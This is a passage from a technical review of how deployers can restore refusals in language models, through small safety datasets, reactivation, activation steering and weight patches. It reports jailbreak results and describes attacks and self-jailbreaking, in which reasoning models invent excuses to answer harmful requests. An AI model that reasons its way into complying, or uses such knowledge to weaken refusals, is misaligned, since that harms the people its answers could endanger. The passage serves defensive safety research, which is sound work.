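Before safety training, the model's accuracy was 57.8% and 38.3% of its replies were safe. Rewriting therefore recovered about three quarters of the accuracy lost in safety training for DirectRefusal, more than half for R1-ACT, and a fifth for STAR-1.

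Two further experiments used DirectRefusal and compared the retrained model's answers to mathematics problems with those of the original model. In the first, as the team added more unaltered safety examples, the answers became less similar to the original ones and accuracy fell from 56.6% to 16.4%. The second is more convincing because it kept the number of examples at 600 and varied only how many of them the model had rewritten. Accuracy rose from 29.0% when the model had rewritten none of them to 66.4% when it had rewritten all of them.

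This is good evidence that a mismatch between the data and the model causes much of the loss, at least for DirectRefusal. It doesn't show that style alone is responsible, because rewriting probably makes DirectRefusal's short, fixed reasoning longer and more varied as well as more familiar to the model. STAR-1's reasoning is already long and varied, which may be why rewriting helped it so little.

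Models trained on the rewritten refusals were also somewhat easier to jailbreak. On WildJailbreak, a set of ready-made jailbreak prompts, 91.2% of replies were safe after training on the rewritten DirectRefusal data, compared with 98.8% after training on the original. For a 32-billion-parameter model, the figures were 82.0% and 91.6%.

The most useful result for a deployer with little hardware came from training on a single graphics card. The team froze a compressed copy of the 7-billion-parameter model and trained only a small set of extra weights on rewritten DirectRefusal data. Average safety across three tests reached 98.7%, with no loss of accuracy. The same procedure with the original data gave exactly the untreated model's score on each safety test, so that run seems to have changed almost nothing and makes a poor comparison.

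Sun and colleagues reduce the tax by changing the training procedure instead of the data. They use reinforcement learning on harmful prompts and reasoning problems together. At each step they compute two gradients, which are lists of the weight changes that each goal calls for: g_s for safety and g_r for reasoning. If the inner product ⟨g_s, g_r⟩ is negative, the goals conflict, and the method replaces g_s with

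g_s − (⟨g_s, g_r⟩ / ‖g_r‖²) g_r.

The method removes the part of the safety update that would harm reasoning. The 7-billion model lost 0.7 points of general ability and the 14-billion model gained 0.5. But the method needs another model to grade every answer, and the team used eight data-centre chips, so it takes more resources than fine-tuning on 1,000 examples.

### Why ten examples can be enough

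Xie and colleagues also trained s1.1-7B on only ten examples from STAR-1. Its average safety rate rose from 38.3% to 98.2%, practically the same as with 1,000 examples. Ten examples are too few to teach a model what is harmful about fraud, hacking, self-harm and everything else in the tests, so the model must already have had most of that knowledge.

In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach (2025) asked reasoning models whether each of the 313 harmful prompts in StrongREJECT was safe. The models labelled 95% to 99% of them unsafe, but when the same prompts were given without that question, attack success rates were between 60% and 95%. The chains of thought often contained a statement that the request was illegal, followed by an excuse the user hadn't given, for instance that someone asking how to steal card details from a shop might be a security professional testing its defences. Yong and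 Bach found such excuses in the reasoning behind 20% to 60% of the harmful answers.

On this account, the model can already recognise harm and refuse, so safety examples mainly have to connect the two. Yong and Bach mixed 50 STAR-1 examples into the data used to train s1.1-7B to reason, and the resulting model refused more than 95% of direct harmful requests. In about 37% of its safe replies, the reasoning still contained an excuse for complying, but the model refused anyway. It was less robust on WildJailbreak, even when trained with all 1,000 STAR-1 examples.

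Very small datasets are bad at teaching a model when not to refuse. In Xie's tests, s1.1-7B answered every harmless XSTest question before safety training. It refused 70% of these questions after training on ten STAR-1 examples and 51% after training on 1,000. After training on the full R1-ACT set, which includes harmless requests, it refused 19%. A deployer that wants a smaller dataset should probably cut harmful prompts and keep plenty of harmless ones.

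### Hidden refusals and shallow ones

If the knowledge is still there, the refusals might be too. *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms* (Li, Si and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) presents evidence that later training for reasoning or medicine masks a model's safety mechanisms without removing them.

Adding a few example refusals to the prompts of two distilled R1 models cut harmful answers to a set of direct requests from 29% to 1% without changing the weights, but accuracy on school mathematics fell by 11 points. Disabling weights that mattered for reasoning but less for safety also made harmful answers clearly rarer. Each weight was scored by its size multiplied by the strength of its input, |W| · ‖X‖₂, and the disabled weights were those in the top 40% on reasoning problems but outside the top 30% on safety data. Disabling a random 20% of weights had no such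 effect. Reasoning training had therefore probably not erased the refusals, since disabling weights could hardly have brought them back if it had.

Disabling a model's reasoning makes it much less useful, so Li and colleagues used the disabled version only as a training target. Their method, SafeReAct, trains a small set of extra weights on a few layers. The training pushes the model's activations towards those of the disabled version on harmful prompts and keeps them near their original values on reasoning problems. It needs harmful prompts but no safe answers, and 300 steps on one data-centre chip were enough. On JailbreakBench, which here consists of direct requests rather than jailbreaks, harmful answers from the 7-billion-parameter model fell from 45% to 1%, and its mathematics accuracy fell by one or two points. For a medical model built on Llama, harmful answers fell from 66% to 6%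 and the score on a medical exam from 77% to 74%.

Refusals that come back this way may still be shallow. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*, compared Llama models before and after their developer's safety training, one token at a time. At each position in a reply they measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D = Σᵥ p_safe(v) log [p_safe(v) / p_base(v)],

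where v runs over the vocabulary and the two probabilities are those that the safety-trained and the original model give to v as the next token. D is zero if safety training left the choice unchanged. On harmful prompts it began at about 1.8 and fell to about 0.5 within 20 tokens. Safety training had mainly changed how a reply starts, a pattern that the paper credits to earlier work by Qi and colleagues. Its own explanation is that the first tokens of an answer get a stronger training signal than later ones.

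A model with weak refusals can stop refusing once an attacker gets it past the opening words of its response. This weakness comes from how developers usually train refusals. An attack that exploits it succeeded 47.5% of the time against a safety-trained Llama 3.1 model. More training can reduce the weakness. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues trained an older Llama model further, penalising tokens that the original model still favoured, and cut the success rate of this kind of attack from 23.0% to 0.5%.

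The two findings are compatible. A safety mechanism could survive reasoning training, become effective again after a small repair, and still control only the first few tokens. The deployer would then have restored refusals, but brittle ones. It's unclear how far this applies to reasoning models, whose first tokens belong to a chain of thought rather than the answer. Bach's team measured the divergence in ordinary chat models. Sun and colleagues measured it in reasoning models they had trained with their own method and found that it stayed high throughout the reply.

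### Models that never had safety training

The evidence suggests that reactivation can work even on a model that never had refusals. According to Li and colleagues, the distilled R1 models did not start from safety-trained models, whereas OpenThinker-7B, another reasoning model they tested, did. SafeReAct worked about equally well on both. Harmful answers fell from 45% to 1% for the 7-billion-parameter R1 model and from 43% to 0% for OpenThinker.

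The R1 models must have learned some tendency to refuse from another source. It could have come from ordinary training text, in which people turn down requests and discuss crimes, or from R1's own examples. None of the experiments used a model whose training data was free of refusals, and any large part of the internet contains many.

The classification test that Yong and Bach used would be a quick first check for a deployer. If a model reliably labels harmful requests as unsafe but answers them anyway, a small dataset will probably restore refusals of direct requests. If it can't tell which requests are harmful, the examples have to teach that too, and ten or even 1,000 may not cover enough cases. This could happen with specialised subjects such as hacking, where a harmful request can look much like routine work.

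### Jailbreak results

STAR-1 tests jailbreak resistance only on WildJailbreak's fixed set of prompts. The models gave safe replies to 50% to 60% of these prompts before retraining and 84.8% to 93.6% afterward. Nobody had adapted the prompts to the retrained models, so a determined attacker would probably do better.

*RealSafe-R1* used PAIR and PAP, two automated attacks that reword harmful requests, and graded replies from 0 (harmless) to 1 (fully harmful). The 32-billion-parameter model's average score fell from 0.73 to 0.27 under PAIR and from 0.61 to 0.10 under PAP. The smallest model had the lowest scores, 0.02 under PAIR and 0.01 under PAP, but it also refused 72% of harmless questions.

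Later papers that used these datasets as baselines report less favorable results. *STAR-S* (2026) trained Qwen3-14B on each and tested it on direct requests and six jailbreak benchmarks. Scores run from 0 to 100, and higher is safer.

| Test | Untreated | STAR-1 data | RealSafe-R1 data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct requests | 93.6 | 99.6 | 100.0 |
| Six jailbreak benchmarks, average | 20.8 | 62.5 | 86.2 |
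| WildJailbreak | 43.4 | 77.2 | 98.1 |
| Hardest benchmark | 3.8 | 12.9 | 42.5 |

Untreated Qwen3-14B clearly has brittle refusals. STAR-1 scored well above its six-benchmark average on WildJailbreak, so its own paper happened to use one of the easier tests. RealSafe-R1 may have done better because a third of its training prompts were jailbreaks.

Sun and colleagues ran three automated attacks against models trained on each dataset. The attacks succeeded 16%, 16% and 8% of the time against models trained on STAR-1, and 11%, 6% and 2% of the time against those trained on RealSafe-R1. But when the same team used PAIR with StrongREJECT's requests, the 7-billion-parameter model gave harmful answers in under 2% of cases with STAR-1, compared with about 10% with RealSafe-R1. So the ranking of the two datasets depends on which harmful requests the tester combines with the attack.

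The main results for SafeReAct come from direct requests, so they can't show whether the reactivated refusals are brittle. At least one paper, *AdvChain* (2025), tests fine-tuned models against an adaptive attack, meaning one designed against the particular defence. The attack targets the chain of thought, and it succeeded easily against conventionally safety-trained reasoning models. Models trained on adversarial chains of thought resisted it much better, with about a fifteenth as many training examples as RealSafe-R1.

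## Steering a model towards refusal while it runs

Unlike fine-tuning, steering towards refusal does not change a model's weights. The method comes from *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024), which studied 13 open-weight chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. In each model, the researchers found a single direction in the activations that controlled refusal. Adding it made the model refuse harmless requests, and removing it made the model answer harmful ones. The same direction can also be used to edit the weights permanently.

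### Finding the refusal direction

To find the direction, a researcher runs the model on a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones. For each prompt, the researcher records the activations at one layer, usually at the last token before the reply. By then the model has processed the whole request and is about to choose its first word. If m₁ is the average activation for the harmful prompts and m₀ the average for the harmless ones, the refusal direction is

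r = (m₁ − m₀) / ‖m₁ − m₀‖,

where ‖·‖ is a vector's length, so r has length 1. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) used 450 prompts of each kind, and other teams have used 100 to 200. Steering then replaces each activation h at the chosen layer with

h′ = h + αr,

where α sets the strength of the push.

Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but an invented example with two shows how this works. Suppose two harmful prompts have activations (5, 4) and (7, 4), and two harmless ones have (2, 0) and (4, 0). The averages are (6, 4) and (3, 0). Their difference, (3, 4), has length 5, so dividing by 5 gives the refusal direction r = (0.6, 0.8). The inner product r·h measures how far an activation h lies along r. It is 6.8 for the harmful average and 1.8 for the harmless one. Assume the model refuses whenever this score is above the midpoint, 4.3.

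Now someone disguises a harmful request so that its activation is (4, 2). The score is 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 2 = 4.0, and the model answers. Steering with α = 5 adds (3, 4), which moves the activation to (7, 6) and the score to 9.0, so the model refuses.

### Why steering every request causes over-refusal

The same push moves the harmless prompt at (4, 0) to (7, 4), where one of the harmful prompts was, and the model refuses it too. In this example, α = 0.5 would block the disguised request without affecting the harmless ones. Real harmful and harmless requests don't separate so neatly, and a push strong enough to stop most jailbreaks usually disrupts ordinary answers.

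In *AlphaSteer*, Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested steering on three chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Adding a fixed refusal vector to every request blocked almost every jailbreak they tried. But Llama-3.1-8B then answered only 4% of XSTest's harmless questions, down from 92%, and refused to summarise the plot of the TV series *Breaking Bad*. Qwen2.5-7B still answered 72% of the XSTest questions, but the share of school mathematics problems it solved fell from 96% to 1%. Strong steering can therefore damage a model's answers even when the model doesn't refuse.

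One improvement is to steer only when a request looks harmful. An earlier method called CAST does this by comparing the request's activation with a learned vector and steering if the similarity crosses a threshold. In Sheng's tests, CAST treated mathematics problems as harmful, and all three models scored zero on them. Kwon, Lim and colleagues (2026) got almost the same result in *ALTSTEER*, where two models answered about 1% or less of the school problems correctly. A threshold that separates one set of harmful and harmless prompts may fail on a subject that neither set contained.

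### AlphaSteer's selective push

Sheng and colleagues replaced the fixed vector with a push that depends on the request:

h′ = h + αΔh,

where Δ is a matrix. They wanted Δh to be close to zero for harmless requests and close to the refusal vector for harmful ones.

For the first goal, they relied on harmless activations lying mostly along some directions and hardly at all along others. The directions perpendicular to every harmless activation form the null space. In the example above, both harmless activations lie on the horizontal axis, so the null space is the vertical axis. A projection matrix P keeps only the part of an activation inside the null space, which here turns (x, y) into (0, y). If Δ = AP, then Δh is zero for every harmless activation h, whatever A contains.

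With real data, the team put the harmless activations into the columns of a matrix H₀ and computed the eigenvectors of H₀H₀ᵀ. Each eigenvalue measures how strongly the harmless activations point along its eigenvector. The team kept the 60% of eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues as the columns of a matrix U, and set P = UUᵀ. These eigenvalues are small but seldom exactly zero, so steering still slightly changes the activations for harmless requests.

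For the second goal, they chose A to minimise

‖APH₁ − R‖² + β‖AP‖²,

where the columns of H₁ are activations from harmful prompts, every column of R is the refusal vector, and the β term discourages large entries. This is a linear regression with an exact solution. In the example, ignoring β and using the unscaled difference (3, 4) as the refusal vector, it gives Δh = (y/4) × (3, 4). With α = 1, the disguised request at (4, 2) gets a push of (1.5, 2) and a new score of 6.5, so the model refuses it. The harmless prompt at (4, 0) does not move.

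The team tested seven jailbreak methods on 100 harmful questions. The attack success rates below are averages of the results for each method.

| Model | Steering | Attack success rate | Harmless XSTest questions answered | School mathematics correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 51% | 92.4% | 81% |
| | Fixed vector | 0% | 4.0% | 65% |
| | AlphaSteer | 7% | 91.2% | 84% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 79% | 97.2% | 96% |
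| | Fixed vector | 0% | 71.6% | 1% |
| | AlphaSteer | 3% | 95.6% | 95% |
| Gemma-2-9B | None | 75% | 82.0% | 79% |
| | Fixed vector | 1% | 6.0% | 0% |
| | AlphaSteer | 2% | 79.2% | 79% |

AlphaSteer blocked nearly as many attacks as the fixed vector and had little effect on ordinary use. On AlpacaEval, a test of general instructions, its answers won about 48% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no loss of quality. The weakest result was on Llama, where 37% of the encoded requests still got harmful answers.

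AlphaSteer needs a lot of harmless data. The team used about 14,000 harmless prompts and 2,000 harmful ones. With only 3,000 harmless prompts, the share of XSTest questions that Llama answered fell from 91% to 58%, because the smaller set covered fewer of the directions that harmless requests use. The computation took only 90 seconds on Llama, while fine-tuning the model to refuse, using the same amount of data, took 20 minutes. The fine-tuned model still gave harmful answers to 31% of the attacks, but it had only simple refusal training, so this result does not show how AlphaSteer would compare with fine-tuning on a carefully filtered dataset like STAR-1.

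None of the seven jailbreak methods appeared in AlphaSteer's training data, but the table's results come from fixed prompts. The team also ran one adaptive attack on Llama, in which the attacker had full access to the steering and optimised each prompt against it for 200 steps. The attack succeeded 42.5% of the time without steering, 20.5% with the fixed vector and 4.5% with AlphaSteer. The fixed vector had blocked every ready-made prompt from the same attack method, so the earlier test greatly overstated its strength. AlphaSteer held up well, but the team tried only one kind of attack on one model, and an attacker could search for longer.

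### What the vector changes inside a model

Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, traced how a refusal vector takes effect in three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. They treated each model as a network of connections between its components and compared runs with and without steering. About 10% of the connections were enough to reproduce 85% of the effect on the model's choice of tokens.

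Much of the effect passes through attention, the part of each layer that combines a token's activation with those of earlier tokens. Attention scores determine how much a token draws on each earlier one, and attention values are the information it draws. When the researchers added the steering vector to harmless requests, the models refused 97% to 100% of them. When the researchers froze the scores at their unsteered levels, the models still refused 86% to 97%, but when they froze the values, the models refused only 1% to 51%. Across these tests and others in which the vector suppressed refusals, freezing the scores reduced steering performance by an average of 8.83%. Steering thus mainly changes the information that tokens pass on, not which tokens the model draws it from.

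The team also compared three methods of finding a refusal vector on two of the models. The vectors were only modestly similar, with cosine similarities of 0.10 to 0.42 (1 would mean the same direction), but they acted through largely the same connections. The researchers could also set 85% to 96% of a vector's numbers to zero and keep most of its effect. Which of these vectors a deployer uses may therefore matter less than when they add it.

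Researchers disagree about whether refusal is a single direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found distinct directions for different kinds of refusal, but steering along any of them had broadly similar effects on refusal and over-refusal. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) found that five directions together did not fully capture refusal in general contexts. One vector can make a model refuse, but it probably doesn't fully describe how the model normally comes to refuse.

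Models also seem to represent harm and refusal separately. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety in several languages, credits Zhao and colleagues with showing that a model can still represent a request as harmful when a jailbreak suppresses its refusal. This could explain why AlphaSteer works on disguised requests, since their activations would still differ from those of harmless ones.

### Written reasoning can counteract steering

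AlphaSteer's tests did not include reasoning models. *Beyond a Single Direction* (Yang, Meier and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to expect different results with reasoning models. The researchers steered DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B away from refusal on 100 harmful requests it had refused, to see how much of the decision the activations controlled.

When the researchers kept the model's original chain of thought and had the model rewrite only the answer, steering reversed 39% of the refusals. A vector taken from the end of the reasoning reversed only slightly more, 43%. Steering reversed 70% when they removed the chain of thought, so the original reasoning had been reinforcing the refusals. When the model wrote new reasoning under steering, it complied with 94% of the requests. It still complied with 48% when the researchers kept the new reasoning but switched steering off.

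If this also works in the opposite direction, a deployer who steers only the final answer may get few extra refusals, because the chain of thought may already lead towards complying. Yong and Bach's finding that reasoning models write excuses for answering harmful requests makes this problem more likely. The deployer would probably have to steer throughout the reasoning, but that would affect hundreds or thousands more tokens, including the reasoning behind ordinary answers.

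Yang and colleagues did not test whether steering can restore refusals, and they used only one model and fixed prompts. Surprisingly, the model refused all 100 requests at baseline, whereas the STAR-1 team judged only 56% of the same model's replies to other harmful prompts safe. The requests may have been easier to refuse, or Yang and colleagues may have used a looser measure of refusal.

### Models with too few refusals

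The refusal direction is hardest to find in models with weak refusals, where it is needed most. Subtracting the average activation for harmless prompts from the average for harmful ones is easy, but if the model answers both kinds of prompt, the difference may reflect only their subjects. Adding it could make the activations for a request about recipes more like those for one about fraud without making the model refuse.

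Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *COSMIC*, tested steering towards refusal on five models with weak refusals. They had removed the refusals from three, and other developers had fine-tuned the other two to comply with everything. The team computed candidate vectors at many layers and chose one without looking at the models' replies. They compared activations instead, and picked the vector that best made activations on harmless prompts resemble those on harmful prompts when added, and did the reverse when removed.

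Steering with these vectors lowered attack success rates by only 10% to 20% on a fixed set of direct requests, with little increase in false refusals. Stronger steering did not reliably help. At double the strength, one of the fine-tuned models returned to roughly its original level of harmful answers, and at two or three times the strength, Gemma-2-9B gave more harmful answers than it did without steering. Siu and colleagues concluded that refusal in such models may not follow a simple direction, or that subtracting averages does not find it.

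A deployer can compute the refusal vector by comparing harmful prompts that the model refuses with harmful prompts that it answers, which avoids confusing refusal with subject matter. *AlphaSteer* did this with 720 harmful prompts, and *ALTSTEER* did it with a sample of 2,500. The method requires enough prompts of both kinds, and a model that answers everything provides no refusals to average. Kimi K3.1 Pro would have the opposite problem, because it complied with only 0.3% of direct requests. At that rate it would answer about two of 720 prompts, so a deployer would have to use jailbreaks to get enough harmful answers.

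*ALTSTEER* uses the resulting vectors v₁, …, v_L, one for each of the model's L layers, to decide whether to steer as well. It computes

s = (1/L) Σ cos(hₗ, vₗ),

the average cosine similarity between the request's activations and the vectors, and steers only if s is above zero. It begins each reply with a strong push towards refusal. As the reply continues, it reduces that push and strengthens a second one towards explaining the refusal and suggesting something safe.

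On Llama-3.1-8B, this changed the content of refusals much more than their number. The share of replies with a safe alternative rose from 22% to 61%, while the refusal rate on the largest test set fell from 74.9% to 73.8%. The new replies were longer and contained harmful information more often. Calculated from the published rates, the share of all replies that offered an alternative but also contained harmful information rose from about 2% to 13%. A deployer worried about harm might prefer the original, shorter refusals.

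The test for when to steer also limits how well the method can repair a weak model. A positive score means that the model is already inclined to refuse, so the method often fails to steer on requests that a weak model is about to answer. Even on Llama, the score missed about a quarter of harmful prompts. As a result, steering helped little on Mistral-7B, which refuses fewer than half of direct harmful requests. Its refusal rate rose from 42% to 51% on one set of 100 requests and from 43% to 46% on another, while the share of harmless XSTest questions it answered fell from 99.2% to 95.6%. All of these results come from fixed prompts.

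Another option is to instruct the model to write refusals. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* had models write both a refusal and an agreement for each request, then computed vectors from the two sets. Even a model that never refuses on its own can usually write "I can't help with that" when instructed, although the vector might capture the wording of a refusal without the judgment behind it. A deployer might also take a direction from a model with better refusals. *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (2026) developed a way to apply one model's direction in another, but used it to suppress refusals, not restore them.

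Fine-tuning on a few safety examples first could also supply the missing refusals. Ten examples worked well on s1.1-7B, so the deployer might then no longer need steering for direct requests.

### What a deployer needs to run it

*AlphaSteer* and *ALTSTEER* both applied steering with standard research software on a single graphics card. A deployer would have to add the same step to its production server. Both papers also tested models that always chose the highest-scoring token, so their results do not show how often a user could get past steering by repeating a request.

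A deployer must tune steering separately for each model. The best layers in Cheng's three models were the 12th, 15th and 20th, and the best token position also differed. AlphaSteer used strengths of 0.5 for Llama, 0.45 for Qwen and 0.14 for Gemma. On one set of requests with scrambled text, AlphaSteer on Llama blocked 2% of requests at a strength of 0.4, 49% at 0.45 and 99% at 0.5. A deployer that tuned the strength using only plain requests could easily set it too low.

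The added delay should be small. In Llama-3.1-8B, each activation has 4,096 numbers, so adding a fixed vector takes 4,096 additions per token at each steered layer. AlphaSteer's matrix needs about 17 million multiplications, which is about 7% more arithmetic in each steered layer, since a layer has roughly 250 million weights. Sheng and colleagues call the overhead negligible but give no timings. Borrowing a direction from another model takes more computation, because the method runs the deployer's model twice for every token.

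For some purposes, prompting the model a second time works as well as steering it. Kwon and colleagues compared *ALTSTEER* with a simple program that detects a bare refusal and prompts the model to rewrite it with a safe suggestion. The program matched *ALTSTEER* on one of four test sets and did better on the other three, using an average of 1.6 model calls per request. It needs no access to activations, but it cannot add a refusal where the model gave none.

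## Writing refusal back into the weights without training

Steering has to be applied whenever the model runs, while a weight patch makes a similar change once. The deployer computes an edit, saves the new weights and serves them with ordinary software. Two papers from November 2026 patch models that have lost refusals through fine-tuning. Both take a refusal direction from the parent, the safety-trained model before fine-tuning, and write it into the fine-tuned model's weights.

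Suppose the travel company chooses a version of Google's Gemma that another firm fine-tuned on financial text, because that version handles refunds and currencies well. The text was harmless, but the model now helps with some requests that the original Gemma refuses. The company doesn't have the other firm's training data and may not have the money or skill to retrain the model, but it can download the original Gemma.

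### How SPECTRA edits a layer

Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues introduced SPECTRA in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026). The method edits one or two matrices in a single layer. Each matrix W turns a list of numbers x into an output h = Wx, which the layer adds to the token's activation.

The researchers first find the parent's refusal direction r by subtracting average activations, as for steering. They then run the fine-tuned model on harmful prompts and collect the outputs of W. A standard matrix calculation, the singular value decomposition, ranks directions by how large these outputs are along them. The top ρ directions form the columns of a matrix U, and the projection Π = UUᵀ keeps only the part of an output that lies along them. SPECTRA then replaces W with

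W′ = W + α r rᵀ Π W,

where α sets the strength of the edit. Applying the new matrix to an input x gives

W′x = Wx + α r rᵀ Π W x = h + α (r·Πh) r.

Since r·Πh is a single number, this equals h + βr with β = α (r·Πh). The edit therefore has the same effect as steering along r with a strength that depends on the input. That strength is proportional to the output's refusal component within the directions that harmful prompts use, so an output with no such component is unchanged. The deployer doesn't need to set a threshold for when to steer, and the model runs as fast as before.

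The earlier two-number example shows how selective this is. In it, r was (0.6, 0.8), two harmful prompts gave (5, 4) and (7, 4), and the model refused when r·h was above 4.3. If these vectors are outputs of W, the harmful ones are largest along roughly u = (0.84, 0.55). With ρ = 1, the edit adds about 4.2α to the score r·h of the disguised request at (4, 2) and about 3.1α to that of the harmless one at (4, 0). At α = 0.1, the disguised request's score rises from 4.0 to 4.4, so the model refuses it, while the harmless request's score rises from 2.4 to 2.7, still well below the threshold.

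The harmless request still gets about three quarters of the push, because Π keeps every direction in which harmful outputs are large, even if harmless outputs are large there too. AlphaSteer's projection instead removes the directions that harmless requests use. SPECTRA's projections also kept between half and three quarters of all directions, although the method is meant to target a small subspace. In one fine-tuned Llama 2 model, though, the researchers found that the edit responded much more strongly to harmful prompts than to harmless ones at the last token before the reply.

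SPECTRA amplifies output along r that the matrix already produces. If there were none, the formula would give a β of zero and the edit would do nothing. In the same Llama 2 model, fine-tuning had reduced the refusal component on harmful prompts by only about a quarter relative to the parent. Almost all of that reduction came from a weaker signal from earlier layers, not from changes to the edited layer's own weights. SPECTRA compensates for the weaker signal but doesn't undo the changes that caused it.

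### Why the parent's direction works better

A fine-tuned model has its own refusal direction, which might make the parent's unnecessary. Chhabra's team compared the two directions on a Llama 2 model fine-tuned on medical text, using a simpler edit without the projection. They measured the result with GCG, an automated attack that uses a model's weights to optimise prompts against it.

GCG attacks succeeded 31% of the time against the unedited model. Writing in the model's own refusal direction lowered this to 25%, and writing the parent model's direction into the same layer lowered it to 4%. Writing the parent's direction one layer later lowered it only to 20%, so a deployer that chose the wrong layer would lose most of the benefit.

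Fine-tuning had weakened both directions by about the same amount, so weakening can't explain the difference. The researchers attribute the difference to how selective the edits are. The edit along the parent's direction responds mainly to harmful prompts, while the edit along the model's own direction responds almost equally to harmful and harmless ones. *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety* (2024) offers some independent support for copying from a parent, as it found that models fine-tuned from the same base share many of the attention components that matter for safety.

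### Uneven protection against attacks

The main tests covered five public models, three fine-tuned from Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters and two from Gemma 2 with 9 billion. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded before and after SPECTRA. GPTFuzz and TAP are automated attacks that need only the model's replies. The last column covers direct harmful requests about medicine, law or finance, depending on the model.

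| Model | Direct requests | GCG | GPTFuzz | TAP | Requests in its field |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, medical | 0 → 0 | 31 → 6 | 8.8 → 0 | 22 → 0 | 28.8 → 11.6 |
| Llama 2, law | 0 → 0 | 66 → 43 | 15.0 → 13.0 | 58 → 0 | 17.0 → 6.5 |
| Llama 2, finance | 0 → 0 | 62 → 47 | 7.8 → 7.8 | 28 → 0 | 8.5 → 7.0 |
| Gemma 2, medical | 1 → 0 | 36 → 0 | 68.6 → 7.0 | 36 → 0 | 20.0 → 5.4 |
| Gemma 2, finance | 21 → 0 | 66 → 1 | 64.7 → 0 | 8 → 10 | 71.8 → 7.0 |

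The Gemma 2 finance model improved most. It answered 102 of 142 harmful finance questions before the edit and 10 afterwards. SPECTRA used no finance data, so the parent's general refusal direction evidently applied to finance too. GCG's success rate fell from 66% to 1%.

On the Llama 2 law model, the same attack's success rate fell only from 66% to 43%. The Llama 2 finance model did even worse. GCG succeeded 47% of the time, and GPTFuzz's success rate didn't change. Chhabra and colleagues don't explain why these two models gained so little. The same developer made both, so its training may have changed them in a way that SPECTRA handles badly.

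All three Llama 2 models already refused every plainly worded general request in the test, so their refusals were mostly brittle, and there was no room for improvement on those requests. GCG requires the model's weights, which users of a hosted service normally don't have, so the GPTFuzz and TAP results are closer to what the travel company would face.

The researchers tested an adaptive attack by running GCG for 500 steps against the patched models themselves. They still think someone could probably design an attack that gets past SPECTRA. The two models tested are also old and small. Llama 2 dates from 2023, and Kimi K3.1 Pro has more than 300 times as many weights as either.

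SPECTRA had little effect on most tests of knowledge and reasoning. The Gemma 2 finance model lost the most, falling from 91% to 86% on a set of yes-or-no questions. As with steering, the deployer has to choose the settings separately for each model. SPECTRA's settings are the layer, the strength α and the number of directions ρ.

### False refusals on ordinary instructions

Chhabra's team also gave each model 1,000 harmless instructions from Alpaca, a public training set, and used another model to count the refusals. The table shows how many percentage points each method added to the refusal rate, averaged over the five models.

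| Method | How it works | Added false refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Activation addition | Adds a fixed vector to every request | 94.0 |
| CAST | Adds a vector when a request looks harmful | 61.9 |
| Steer2Edit | Turns a steering vector into weight edits | 20.1 |
| SafeMERGE | Merges selected layers with a safer model's | 15.0 |
| ROSI | Writes a safety direction into the weights | 7.5 |
| SPECTRA | Writes in the parent's direction selectively | 0.2 |

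Activation addition made the models refuse almost everything, as it did in Sheng's tests. ROSI comes from Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *Turning the Spell Around*, and its formula suggests why SPECTRA might do better. With s as the safety direction and w̄ as the average of the rows of W, ROSI sets

W′ = W + α s w̄ᵀ.

ROSI changes the output from h to h + α (w̄·x) s, where w̄·x is the average of the numbers in h. That average doesn't measure harm, so ROSI doesn't distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, whereas SPECTRA's r·Πh partly does.

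The comparison still makes SPECTRA look better than the evidence supports. It gives no attack success rates for the other methods, and a weak edit causes few false refusals but also blocks few attacks. On the Llama 2 law model, where SPECTRA did little against GCG, false refusals fell by 0.8 points. The other teams' methods may also have been run with less suitable settings. Abu Shairah and colleagues reported that the original Llama 2 chat model's compliance with harmless instructions rose from 98.8% to 99.8% after ROSI, whereas Chhabra's team found that ROSI increased false refusals by 6.9 to 9.5 points on its fine-tuned versions of the model.

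More importantly, Alpaca contains everyday instructions that few models would refuse. Unlike XSTest, it doesn't test harmless requests that sound dangerous. The 0.2-point figure is some evidence that guests could still change their bookings, but not that the assistant would answer a question about how thieves get into hotel rooms.

### One patch for a whole model family

SPECTRA needs a new calculation for every fine-tuned model. Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, tried to avoid this with a patch that a deployer computes once from a parent and reuses on any model fine-tuned from it. For each matrix W in the parent, Safety Direction Adapter (SDA) computes

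ΔW = λ v (vᵀW),

where v is a safety direction of length 1 and λ sets the strength. Every column of ΔW is a multiple of v, which makes it a rank-1 matrix. A patch for a matrix with 2,048 rows and columns therefore needs only 4,096 stored numbers, although the matrix has about 4.2 million. Deployers can attach or detach the patch in a standard file format without altering the original weights.

If the fine-tuned model's matrix is V, the patched output is

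(V + ΔW)x = Vx + λ (v·Wx) v.

The patch adds a fraction λ of what the parent's matrix would have written along v. The signal comes from the parent's weights, so it is available even if fine-tuning has removed it from V. Han and Takahashi favour a version in which each layer has its own direction and λ is 0.2 for small models and 0.4 for larger ones. Finding the directions for a small model family took one or two minutes on a single older data-centre chip. The same vectors could be misused to weaken refusals, so the researchers plan to release them in stages.

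### An audit of public fine-tunes

Han and Takahashi wanted to test SDA on other people's published models, as a deployer would find them. They began with 2,688 public models derived from four small bases. They used a language model to check the descriptions of the 1,298 that mentioned fine-tuning or safety, and only 147 documented any safety aims or measures. They selected eight models related to Llama-3.2-1B and four fine-tuned from Qwen3-1.7B from this pool, and later added four derivatives each of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3.5-27B. They preferred well-documented models, so the averages don't represent public models as a whole.

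The team used 15 benchmarks to give each model four scores from 0 to 100, where higher is always better:

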